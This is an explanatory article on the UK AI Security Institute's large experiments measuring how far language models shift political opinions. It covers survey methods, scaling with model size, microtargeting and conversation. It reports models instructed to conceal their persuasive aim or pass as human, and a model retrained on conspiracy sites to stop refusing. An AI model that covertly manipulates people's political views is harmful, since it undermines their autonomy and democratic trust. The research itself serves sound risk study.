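# The UK AI Security Institute's Large-Scale Experiments on AI Political Persuasion

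## How persuasion is measured, and why a government institute began to measure it

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since December 2024, it and university researchers have run a series of experiments on political persuasion. Tens of thousands of people have exchanged typed messages with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one side of a political question, then compared the participants' opinions with those of people nobody had tried to persuade. They wanted to know how much these conversations change people's opinions, what makes one model more persuasive than another, how long the change lasts and whether people act on it.

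### The institute and its partners

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was only a few months old when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. During the summit, ministers renamed the taskforce the AI Safety Institute and put it "on a permanent footing", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its task is to find out what new AI systems can do before their abilities surprise the government. It is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model.

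The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four areas for early testing, two of which involved persuasion. One covered malicious people who might use AI for "human persuasion" and large disinformation campaigns, and the other covered effects on society, including manipulation and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. When it set out its approach to testing three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) added the concern that an AI system acting on its own might persuade or deceive the humans around it. The political experiments bear mainly on misuse and effects on society.

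Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, took charge of the work on society. Hogarth, the institute's chair, announced his appointment in *Third progress report* (2024). Summerfield later became a senior author on the main persuasion study. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade* lists the study's partners as the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Of the two lead authors, Kobi Hackenburg worked at both the AI Security Institute and Oxford, and Ben Tappin at the LSE. The AI Security Institute's parent department paid for the research, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) disclosed in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

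On 14 February 2025, while the main study was under way, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stressed weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Research on political opinion nevertheless continued. Kyle spoke of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and the institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists "Human Influence" as one of six areas of risk. The stated concern is that AI could destabilise society by manipulating large groups of people. In its account of the main study, the institute acknowledged that there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, and justified the work as preparation.

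### What people expected of larger models

How worried one should be depends partly on how language models improve. Developers train them in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text, and a computer adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. This stage produces most of a model's core abilities and uses the vast majority of the computing power, according to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper of October 2023. Post-training is all later training. Developers use smaller amounts of more carefully chosen material, such as sample conversations, to turn a text predictor into a system that answers questions and behaves as they intend. Anyone who uses the finished model can still steer it with a prompt, the written instructions it receives before it replies. Prompts can matter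 a good deal. For example, models solve more mathematics problems when the prompt tells them to work step by step. Somebody who wanted a more persuasive model could therefore write a better prompt, change the post-training, or pay for more pre-training, which is by far the most expensive option.

The common fear in 2023 and early 2024 was that scaling up pre-training would make models more persuasive. Researchers had discovered "scaling laws", regularities that let them use the amount of computing power and data that go into a model to forecast how well it will predict the next word. These laws had held while both amounts grew by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and average scores on many other tasks had risen too. If persuasiveness improved in the same way, every larger model would be more persuasive than the last. But the same discussion paper cautioned that although averages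 over many tasks improve predictably, single abilities may improve slowly or appear suddenly, and nobody could reliably say in advance how a given ability would develop.

Who would hold the power to persuade depended partly on how much more persuasive larger models were. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that if persuasiveness rose steeply with model size, the few organisations that control the largest models would have an advantage. If cheap post-training worked just as well, a propagandist with a small free model and a laptop might be as persuasive as they were.

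*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) cited an international survey in which majorities in all 29 countries worried about the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. In another survey, 2,778 AI researchers ranked large-scale manipulation of opinion among the most concerning and plausible risks of future systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned of "superhuman persuasion" in October 2023, and more than 40 per cent of the world's population was due to vote in 2024. OpenAI also confirmed that several state actors had used its models in covert influence operations. This evidence showed that the worry was widespread and that some people were trying to use AI to influence opinion, but it did not measure whether anyone's opinion had changed.

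In April 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study in which people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. Each new generation of Claude produced a larger average shift than the one before, and arguments by the newest model, Claude 3 Opus, were not reliably more or less persuasive than arguments by human writers. Anthropic described the increase across generations as a general scaling trend. The results are weaker evidence that model size caused the increase than this description suggests, because successive generations of a commercial model can also differ in their training data and post-training. Other early studies also found that AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*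 (2026) later compared AI with champion debaters and found AI more persuasive.

Researchers usually address disputes about a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a computer can mark in minutes. Persuasion has no such answers, because whether an argument is persuasive depends on the people who read it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore argued in their 2024 paper that researchers have to observe attitudes changing in a real and varied population. Anthropic tried using models as the audience instead of running experiments on people, but found that the models' scores corresponded poorly with human judgments. Its researchers suspected that models favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they receive, or cannot judge complex social phenomena.

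### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment is a study in which chance decides what each respondent sees, and everyone then answers the same questions. The institute's main study, run from December 2024 to May 2025, followed this order:

1. Adults in the UK, whom the researchers recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific, passed a short writing test. They read a consent form explaining that they might talk with an AI, and gave their age and other personal details.
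2. A computer assigned each person one political issue at random. The person rated three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing.
3. The computer then assigned the person, again at random, to a treatment group or a control group. In the main treatment groups a language model argued for a set position, over at least two and at most ten turns of conversation. The control group had no persuasive conversation.
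4. Everyone rated the same statements again. At the end the researchers told participants what the study had been about.

The persuasive effect is the average opinion of the treatment group after the conversation, minus the average opinion of the control group at the same point. It is measured in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 5 pp means that average agreement is five points higher than it would have been without the persuasion. It does not mean that five people in a hundred changed sides or would vote differently.

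No one can observe the same person both with and without a political conversation with an AI, so researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group that has the conversation or a control group that doesn't. If the groups are large, they will resemble each other in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait, including those no one thought to ask about. Researchers can therefore use the control group's views to estimate what the treatment group would have thought without the conversation. In some experiments, the control group also talks with an AI, but about a non-political subject. This arrangement, called an active control, separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of chatting with a machine.

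In an invented example of the calculation, twelve people rate the statement "Cities should charge drivers a fee to enter the centre". Six then talk with a model that argues for the fee, and the other six do not.

| Person | Treatment: before | Treatment: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 45 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 40 | 52 | 45 | 46 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 58 |
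| 5 | 60 | 68 | 60 | 63 |
| 6 | 65 | 71 | 73 | 76 |
| **Average** | **45** | **55** | **48** | **51** |

The treatment group moved 10 points, from 45 to 55, but the control group also moved 3 points without hearing any argument. People reconsider when they are asked a question twice, or they guess what the researchers hope to see. A simple before-and-after comparison counts these changes as persuasion. Anthropic's 2024 study used this kind of measure. As a check, it also tested arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no movement. This suggests that participants were not answering carelessly, but opinions on a road charge can drift more easily than beliefs about such facts.

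Comparing the two groups afterwards gives 55 − 51 = 4 pp. This removes the drift, but now luck gets in the way: the treatment group happened to start 3 points lower. Adjustment for prior opinion deals with that. The researchers fit an equation to everyone's answers,

after = *a* + *b* × treatment + *c* × before + error,

where "treatment" is 1 for people who talked with the persuader and 0 for the control group. The number *c* describes how closely second answers follow first answers, and *b* is the adjusted persuasive effect. For these twelve people *c* comes out at 0.916. The treatment group's low start therefore hid about 0.916 × 3 ≈ 2.7 points, and the adjusted effect is about 6.7 pp.

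With thousands of participants, the groups start out with nearly the same average opinion, so adjusting for initial opinions hardly changes the estimate. The adjustment still increases precision, which is the reason Hackenburg and colleagues gave for it in 2025. Much of the variation in final answers was there at the beginning, and the adjustment removes it. The experiment also works without the first question. In the 2024 study, the researchers asked for opinions only once, after the treatment, and adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge instead.

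### How sure one can be of the number

A different twelve people, randomly assigned, would have given a different estimate. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true effect. For the invented data, the unadjusted effect of 4 pp has an interval from about −17 to +25, which is compatible with the model having moved people away from the position it argued for. The adjusted effect has a much narrower interval, from about 4.5 to 9.0, though adjustment helps less with real answers, which are far less tidy. Researchers call an effect statistically significant when its interval excludes zero, even if the effect is small.

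A confidence interval is also reliable only if the researchers didn't pick the comparison because of its result. A large dataset allows hundreds of comparisons, and some will appear significant by chance. The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers file a plan before collecting data that states what they will compare and how. Hackenburg and colleagues pre-registered both the 2024 study and the later conversation experiments, and marked the analyses they added afterwards, which readers can reasonably give less weight.

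Dropout is a harder problem because it can undo the randomization. If people who dislike being argued with leave early, those who remain in the treatment group will be more agreeable, and the persuader will seem more persuasive than it is. In the main study, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants left after assignment without giving a final opinion, and there were some signs that the rate differed between groups. The researchers repeated their calculations as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the key results held. Such small losses could hardly produce a large effect, though they could matter for a difference of a fraction of a point. Other objections, such as that participants report agreement to please the researchers, are harder to resolve by calculation.

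Measuring how model size affects persuasion takes far more people than testing whether AI persuades at all. Suppose that final opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, meaning that answers typically lie about that far from the average. By the standard formula, an experiment then needs roughly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5 pp effect. The same chance of detecting a 1 pp difference between two models requires about 9,800 people per model, or about 3,500 if first and final answers correlate at 0.8 and the researchers adjust for the first. Anthropic's study had 3,832 participants in total, with three people reading each argument.

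## 2024: written messages and diminishing returns to model size

In April and May 2024, researchers ran a survey experiment with 25,982 US adults, a sample large enough to compare many models of different sizes. The experiment tested static messages, meaning that people read one fixed text and could not reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, found that larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but that each further increase in size added less persuasiveness.

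The study came from the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In the first version, a June 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues listed the government's AI Safety Institute as one of several funders. Hackenburg, the lead author and an Oxford doctoral student, then continued this research at the institute and by 2026 led its work on AI persuasion, according to *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an interview Falling Walls published for a science prize. The final version appeared in the journal PNAS in March 2025. Its main figures match the preprint's, but its title no longer includes the phrase "log scaling law".

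### Twenty-four models, one message per reader

The team wanted models that differed in little besides size, measured by the number of parameters. It chose 22 open models, which anyone can download and retrain, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families. Developers mostly use the same design and similar training data for every model in a family. The team started with versions that had only been pre-trained and fine-tuned each one on the same 10,000 examples of general instructions and good answers. None of this training was designed to make the models persuasive.

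A pilot with 2,325 people suggested that this light training was enough. The team trained separate copies of Llama 2 7B on three public sets of examples. The resulting models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from one another or from the version that Meta, Llama's developer, had post-trained at much greater expense. The main experiment also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading commercial models of the time whose developers had not disclosed their sizes.

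Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy positions, 720 in total. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, and maintaining foreign aid spending. For comparison, the team used ten messages by human researchers, one per issue, that had changed opinions in an earlier experiment. 75 per cent of participants read a message by a model, 5 per cent read a human one, and 20 per cent, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy on a 0–100 scale.

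### The logarithmic relation

The team estimated each message's persuasive effect against the control group and then fitted a line relating those effects to model size:

effect in pp = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ average size)

The average size was 37.9 billion parameters, so a model of that size moved opinion by 5.77 pp (95 per cent confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The natural logarithm, ln, rises by one whenever its input is multiplied by about 2.718, so each such increase in model size adds 1.26 pp. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 pp (1.26 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9 pp (1.26 × ln 10). The interval for the slope of 1.26 runs from 0.65 to 1.87, so the tenfold gain could be from 1.5 to 4.3 pp.

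On a graph whose horizontal axis marks sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion at equal distances, this relation is a straight line. Every step along the axis adds the same number of points, but takes ten times as many extra parameters as the step before:

| Increase in size | Parameters added | Predicted gain | Gain per extra billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 billion | 9 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.32 pp |
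| 10 to 100 billion | 90 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.03 pp |
| 100 to 1,000 billion | 900 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.003 pp |

These are diminishing returns, though 2.9 pp is still half the average model's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless described the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. They based this partly on direct comparisons, in which Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 13B (7 and 13 billion parameters) were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

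The fitted line does not predict this. The team cautiously assumed that the two commercial models had at least 300 billion parameters each. (One sentence in the PNAS version has "<300B", apparently a misprint for the preprint's ">300B".) Between 7 and 300 billion parameters, the line predicts a gap of 1.26 × ln(300/7), or about 4.7 pp. But the line describes an average, and models of the same size differed with a standard deviation of about 1 pp. The small models also had few readers. The assignment probabilities imply about 350 people for Qwen1.5-7B, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 4 pp or more. And with 14 models in the smallest group, one or two were likely to look good by chance. The contrasts are good evidence that a model small enough for a laptop can come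 near the best models of early 2024, but they are too imprecise to show that it equals them.

Persuasion depended as much on the message and the issue as on the model. The effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, and the average effects for different issues had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Messages about affirmative action had little effect at any model size, while those about privatizing veterans' healthcare had larger effects that increased more with model size.

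### Task completion and the predicted ceiling

On a logarithmic line, persuasiveness rises by 2.9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size, without limit. The team based its prediction that persuasiveness would soon stop rising on two further analyses, neither of which was pre-registered.

The researchers also fitted other curves to the same data. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens towards a maximum. Extended beyond the data, it implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 pp over one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 pp. A power law, which keeps climbing, implied as much as 5 pp. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average errors were 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic line and 1.51 for the power law. Because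 the curves fit similarly well up to 300 billion parameters, they are a weak basis for choosing between gains of 1 and 5 pp for much larger models.

In the other analysis, the team examined why larger models were more persuasive. They gave every message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. Two authors scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 581 of 600 judgments. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96 per cent of the time, so the team used it to score the rest. They also measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading, and moral and emotional language.

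Only task completion predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less did not persuade at all, and nearly all the gain came between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and after adjusting for the score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. On this account, the smallest models fail because they ramble or argue the wrong side, and size helps until a model can reliably write a coherent short essay. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so a larger model could not improve on them in this respect.

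That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The researchers did not assign task completion at random, so another skill that improves with model size, such as choosing better arguments, could be what makes larger models more persuasive. The preprint said that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, while the PNAS version made the weaker claim that it "may mediate" it.

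### How the prediction has held up

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 pp, averaged over issues, but only for single messages from models that had not been trained to persuade and had no information about the reader. Later evidence fits the prediction within those limits. In the conversation experiments that followed, some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking with a model. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 pp (41 per cent) for GPT-4o and 3.60 pp (52 per cent) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that each model's messages had an effect of about 7 pp, although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used around five times as much computing power in pre-training. The comparison is loose because the two models were tested on different participants in different studies.

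Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, objected that the 2024 study stopped at Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. In their first experiment, newer models raised the share of people who supported an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But those models held conversations, and in 2025 a tenfold increase in computing power still made models more persuasive in that format. The result therefore does not show whether newer models write more persuasive static messages.

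Training a model to persuade is a more direct way to overcome the diminishing returns to model size. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) trained small models on 1.57 million pairs of similar company tweets, in which one tweet had more likes than the other. The trained models outscored GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were 13 to 100 times larger. This is only indirect evidence about political opinion, because the training rewarded likes and much of the scoring was automatic.

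Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, ran an experiment with 835 Americans and ten issues, measuring opinions before and after participants read a message. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained it on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, which increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but clear improvement. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. The experiment supports the view that training can make a small model more persuasive in writing, but it does not show whether such a model could move opinion by more than 12 pp. The improvement was measured against the model trained only on conspiracy websites, which may have been an unusually poor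 persuader. GPT-4's messages were also no more persuasive than a neutral text in this experiment, whereas GPT-4 had moved opinion by several points in Hackenburg's experiments.

### Messages tailored to the reader

In 2024 many people also feared that a model could write a different message for every voter. Campaigns use the term microtargeting for using personal data to fit a political message to its recipient. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. The work began as Hackenburg's master's thesis at Oxford, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Kobi Hackenburg* profile.

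Participants first gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. A web application then passed one, three, five, seven or nine of these facts to GPT-4, which wrote a message of about 200 words for that person on the spot. The instructions told it to use the facts without mentioning them and to pass as human. A second group read messages that GPT-4 had tailored to false details, a third read a generic message, and a control group read nothing. The effects, in percentage points, were:

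| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored to false details | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| **All four, weighted by precision** | **4.83** | **3.12** | **6.20** |

Tailored messages persuaded people, but no more than generic ones did, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Overall, generic messages were 1.37 pp more persuasive, but this difference was not significant. Its reported p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about 3.6 pp in favour of generic messages to 0.8 pp in favour of tailored ones, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely, though a small one remains possible. The estimated gain from giving GPT-4 more facts, 0.13 pp per additional fact, was also not significant.

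Hackenburg and Margetts offered several explanations. The best arguments on these issues may work on most people, or GPT-4 may have modeled particular groups' beliefs poorly and relied on stereotypes. The tailoring was also weak. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think the message would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves.

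Other researchers had found the opposite when they tailored messages to psychological profiles. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies with a total of 1,788 people, in which ChatGPT messages matched to the recipient's psychology influenced people more than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion, because people may rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds.

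Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, argued in a letter to PNAS that the null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics". In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that GPT-4 had tailored the messages only slightly and that other methods might work. But they defended using traits such as age and party because real campaigns have this information, whereas personality scores are hard to obtain. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. When the institute's researchers tried personalization in conversation, it increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point on average.

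## December 2024 to May 2025: three experiments with conversation, and what model size added

The institute's main study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, consisted of three survey experiments in which people talked with a model instead of reading a fixed message. Hackenburg and colleagues used these experiments to compare the two formats and to test whether larger models are also more persuasive in conversation.

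### Three studies and 707 political statements

| | Dates | Final opinions collected | Models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 4 December 2024 to 12 January 2025 | 29,560 | 13 | Compare models of different sizes |
| Study 2 | 7 March to 10 April 2025 | 27,605 | 5 | Test training meant to make models more persuasive |
| Study 3 | 17 April to May 2025 | 19,812 | 4 | Answer remaining questions with leading commercial models |

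The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but many people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 different individuals. The researchers counted 19 models. They estimate that pre-training the largest, xAI's Grok-3, took about 64,000 times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

In each conversation the model argued for one statement about British policy. For the first conversation of Study 1, the researchers took ten statements from YouGov polls. They wanted a range of subjects and a balance of left and right. They also wanted statements with moderate public support, because opinions that start near 0 or 100 have little room to move. One statement called for net zero carbon emissions by 2050, and another for letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

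A model might happen to be good at arguing for the ten original statements, so the researchers assembled a much larger set for the second conversation of Study 1 and for the two later studies. They collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain or about named people, which left 384. They also listed 15 policy areas. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative statements on each sub-topic, 360 in total. The researchers checked all 744 by hand and kept 697, which brought the total to 707 with the original ten.

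The researchers described the statements as politically balanced, but by their own classification 49 per cent of the larger set leaned towards Labour, 31 per cent towards the Conservatives and 20 per cent towards neither. This does not distort comparisons between models, because models and statements were paired at random, but the average effects reflect left-leaning arguments somewhat more than right-leaning ones.

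### One participant's path through Study 1

A hypothetical participant first takes the writing test, in which she describes one thing she would change about the world and explains why. GPT-4 marks her answer as coherent or not. Its instructions give "i like to buy cars" as an example of a failing answer and "I want much less inequality in society" as a passing one. She then reports her education, party, ideology and trust in AI, among other things, and answers two questions about Parliament that measure political knowledge.

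The computer assigns her the statement on net zero, which includes the words "even if this means that the costs of food, fuel and housing will increase". She rates three items from 0 to 100. Her support for the policy is 40, her agreement that it "would be a bad idea" is 70, and her agreement that it "would have good consequences" is 50. Agreeing with the second item means opposing the policy, so the researchers count it as 100 − 70 = 30. Her opinion score is the average of 40, 30 and 50, which is 40. She explains her opinion in a text box.

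She is then randomly assigned, with a 75 per cent chance of a persuasive conversation, a 5 per cent chance of reading a persuasive message, and a 20 per cent chance of joining the control group. Most of the control group also talked with an AI, about a subject such as dogs, office work or iPhones, and the rest read a non-political text. She gets a persuasive conversation. Further random draws give her Llama 3 405B, the largest open model in the study, and storytelling, one of eight persuasion strategies. Another decides whether the model receives her first rating and her explanation. About one participant in 107 would get exactly this combination, but the researchers didn't need to analyse such small groups separately. They compared models by averaging over all the strategies, and strategies by averaging over all the models, so each conversation contributed to several comparisons.

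The researchers instructed the model to greet the participant, persuade them to support the statement, and not reveal this goal. If the participant already agreed, the model was to make them agree "EVEN MORE". Participants had to stay for two turns to earn their fee and could continue for up to ten. Persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants typically wrote about seven messages in Study 1 and five or six in the later studies. Since the extra turns earned them nothing, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people found the conversations engaging. However, everyone in the sample had chosen to do paid surveys and had passed a writing test.

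Afterwards she rates the three items again, sees how her support has changed, and is asked why. Some participants in Study 1 answered again a month later.

### Conversation compared with a written message

The advantage of conversation over a 200-word message was 2.94 pp for GPT-4o in Study 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43) and 3.60 pp for GPT-4.5 in Study 3 (2.55 to 4.65). The messages, which 1,503 and 926 people read, had effects of 6.1 and 6.9 pp. Conversation was thus about half as persuasive again as reading, for both models. (The researchers gave the advantage for GPT-4o as 41 per cent, but 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1.)

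Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial opinion. For neutral participants the direction was meant to be random, but a programming error in the immigration experiment gave all of them the liberal argument. GPT-4 used one of four methods: a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn conversation that made direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, a technique from counselling, the model asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves and was instructed not to introduce new arguments.

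Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the conversations would be more persuasive than the messages, and that the motivational interview would be the most persuasive of all. Instead, the two kinds of message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The researchers concluded that messages are a much simpler way to persuade people than conversations.

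The two results differ less than they appear to, partly because the effects are small. If a message moves opinion by 3 pp and conversation increases that effect by half, the gain is only 1.5 pp. Argyle and colleagues had about 310 people per group on each topic and calculated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp, so they could have missed a proportional gain as large as the one in the British studies.

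Their effects may have been smaller because of the questions they asked. On immigration, they asked about border spending, the number of immigrants and the rules for business visas. The British participants rated the exact statement the model had just argued for, and an argument can change someone's mind about one policy without changing their view of related ones. The direction of the arguments is a less likely explanation. A model that always opposes its listener should produce larger effects, because in the British studies people who initially disagreed moved more than the average participant.

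The experiments also tested different things. Argyle and colleagues tested whether responding makes people think harder and so makes the same arguments more persuasive. They therefore tried to keep the arguments alike across treatments. To check this, they had GPT-4o summarise each text in one sentence, and the summaries for the different treatments largely overlapped. Their participants spent between a few seconds and a few minutes on the treatment, while the British conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The model in the British experiments could also add new points in every turn, so participants usually received much more material than in a 200-word message.

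Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the advantage of conversation over a static message. That is fair for long conversations with these two models, because the advantage appeared in two studies with different statements and participants. But they did not vary the amount of material separately from the opportunity to reply, so their comparison does not show that replying itself persuades anyone. This distinction may matter little to a propagandist who can hold people's attention for nine minutes, but it matters more for predicting whether a long article would work as well as a conversation.

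### Persuasiveness and computing power

For the conversation experiments, the researchers measured a model's size by its effective compute, the number of calculations that went into pre-training, instead of by its parameters. For the open models, their figures follow a simple rule:

effective compute = 6 × parameters × pre-training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its effective compute is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 720 × 10²¹ calculations. Qwen1.5-14B has 14 billion parameters but was trained on only 4 trillion tokens, which gives 336 × 10²¹, so it is the smaller model by this measure.

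As in 2024, the researchers isolated the effect of size by giving the same general training to open models that had received only pre-training. This time they trained ten models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families on 100,000 sample conversations, after removing those in which an AI refused a request or mentioned being an AI. Because these chat-tuned models all received the same post-training, differences between them must come from pre-training.

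One pair of models shows why this precaution was necessary. The team tested two versions of Qwen1.5-72B with the same pre-training, one that the team had chat-tuned and one that Qwen's developer had post-trained. The first moved opinion by 6.26 pp and the second by 8.68 pp. Anyone who compared the developer's version with a smaller chat-tuned model would have mistakenly attributed the extra 2.4 pp to size.

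Among chat-tuned models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25). For Study 1 the fitted line is

effect in pp = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(compute in units of 10²¹ calculations)

where log₁₀ rises by one whenever compute rises tenfold. The measured effects lie fairly close to it:

| Chat-tuned model | Compute (10²¹ calculations) | Measured effect (pp) | Fitted line (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
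| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.68 | 3.02 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.07 | 3.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.44 | 4.50 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.89 | 5.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 720 | 5.24 | 5.66 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.35 | 5.71 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.26 | 6.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6,300 | 7.95 | 7.38 |
| Llama 3 405B | 36,450 | 8.70 | 8.78 |

The Qwen and Llama families differ in training data as well as size, and the two largest models are both Llamas, so part of the slope could reflect the family. That part is probably small, because there are also gains within each family, of about 2.2 pp per tenfold increase in size from the smallest to the largest Qwen and about 2.0 pp from the smallest to the largest Llama.

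It is less certain that the line stays straight. The smallest models fall below it, several in the middle lie above it, and the largest is almost exactly on it, a pattern that a flattening curve would produce. A flexible curve fitted to the chat-tuned models predicted the results somewhat better than the line, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers kept the line. With only ten models in Study 1 and two more results from Study 2, a real flattening would be hard to detect.

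Across all 17 models with no special training in persuasion, the gain was 1.59 pp per tenfold increase (1.07 to 2.13). The researchers had pre-registered this analysis, and weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the result. The models post-trained by their developers showed no reliable trend on their own, with an estimated gain of 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85). In Study 2, for instance, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o each moved opinion by 8.45 pp, although GPT-4o probably used about 15 times as much compute.

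That interval includes both zero and 1.59, so the results for commercial models do not show that scale has stopped mattering. There were few of these models, and their compute is uncertain. The main table lists GPT-4o at 38,100 × 10²¹ calculations, following estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, while a supplementary table lists it at 153,000 × 10²¹, four times as much. The slope for commercial models was nevertheless significantly lower than the slope for chat-tuned ones, by 1.39 pp (0.11 to 2.72). Differences in post-training may hide the benefit of scale, or the benefit may shrink among the most advanced models, but these data cannot show which explanation is right.

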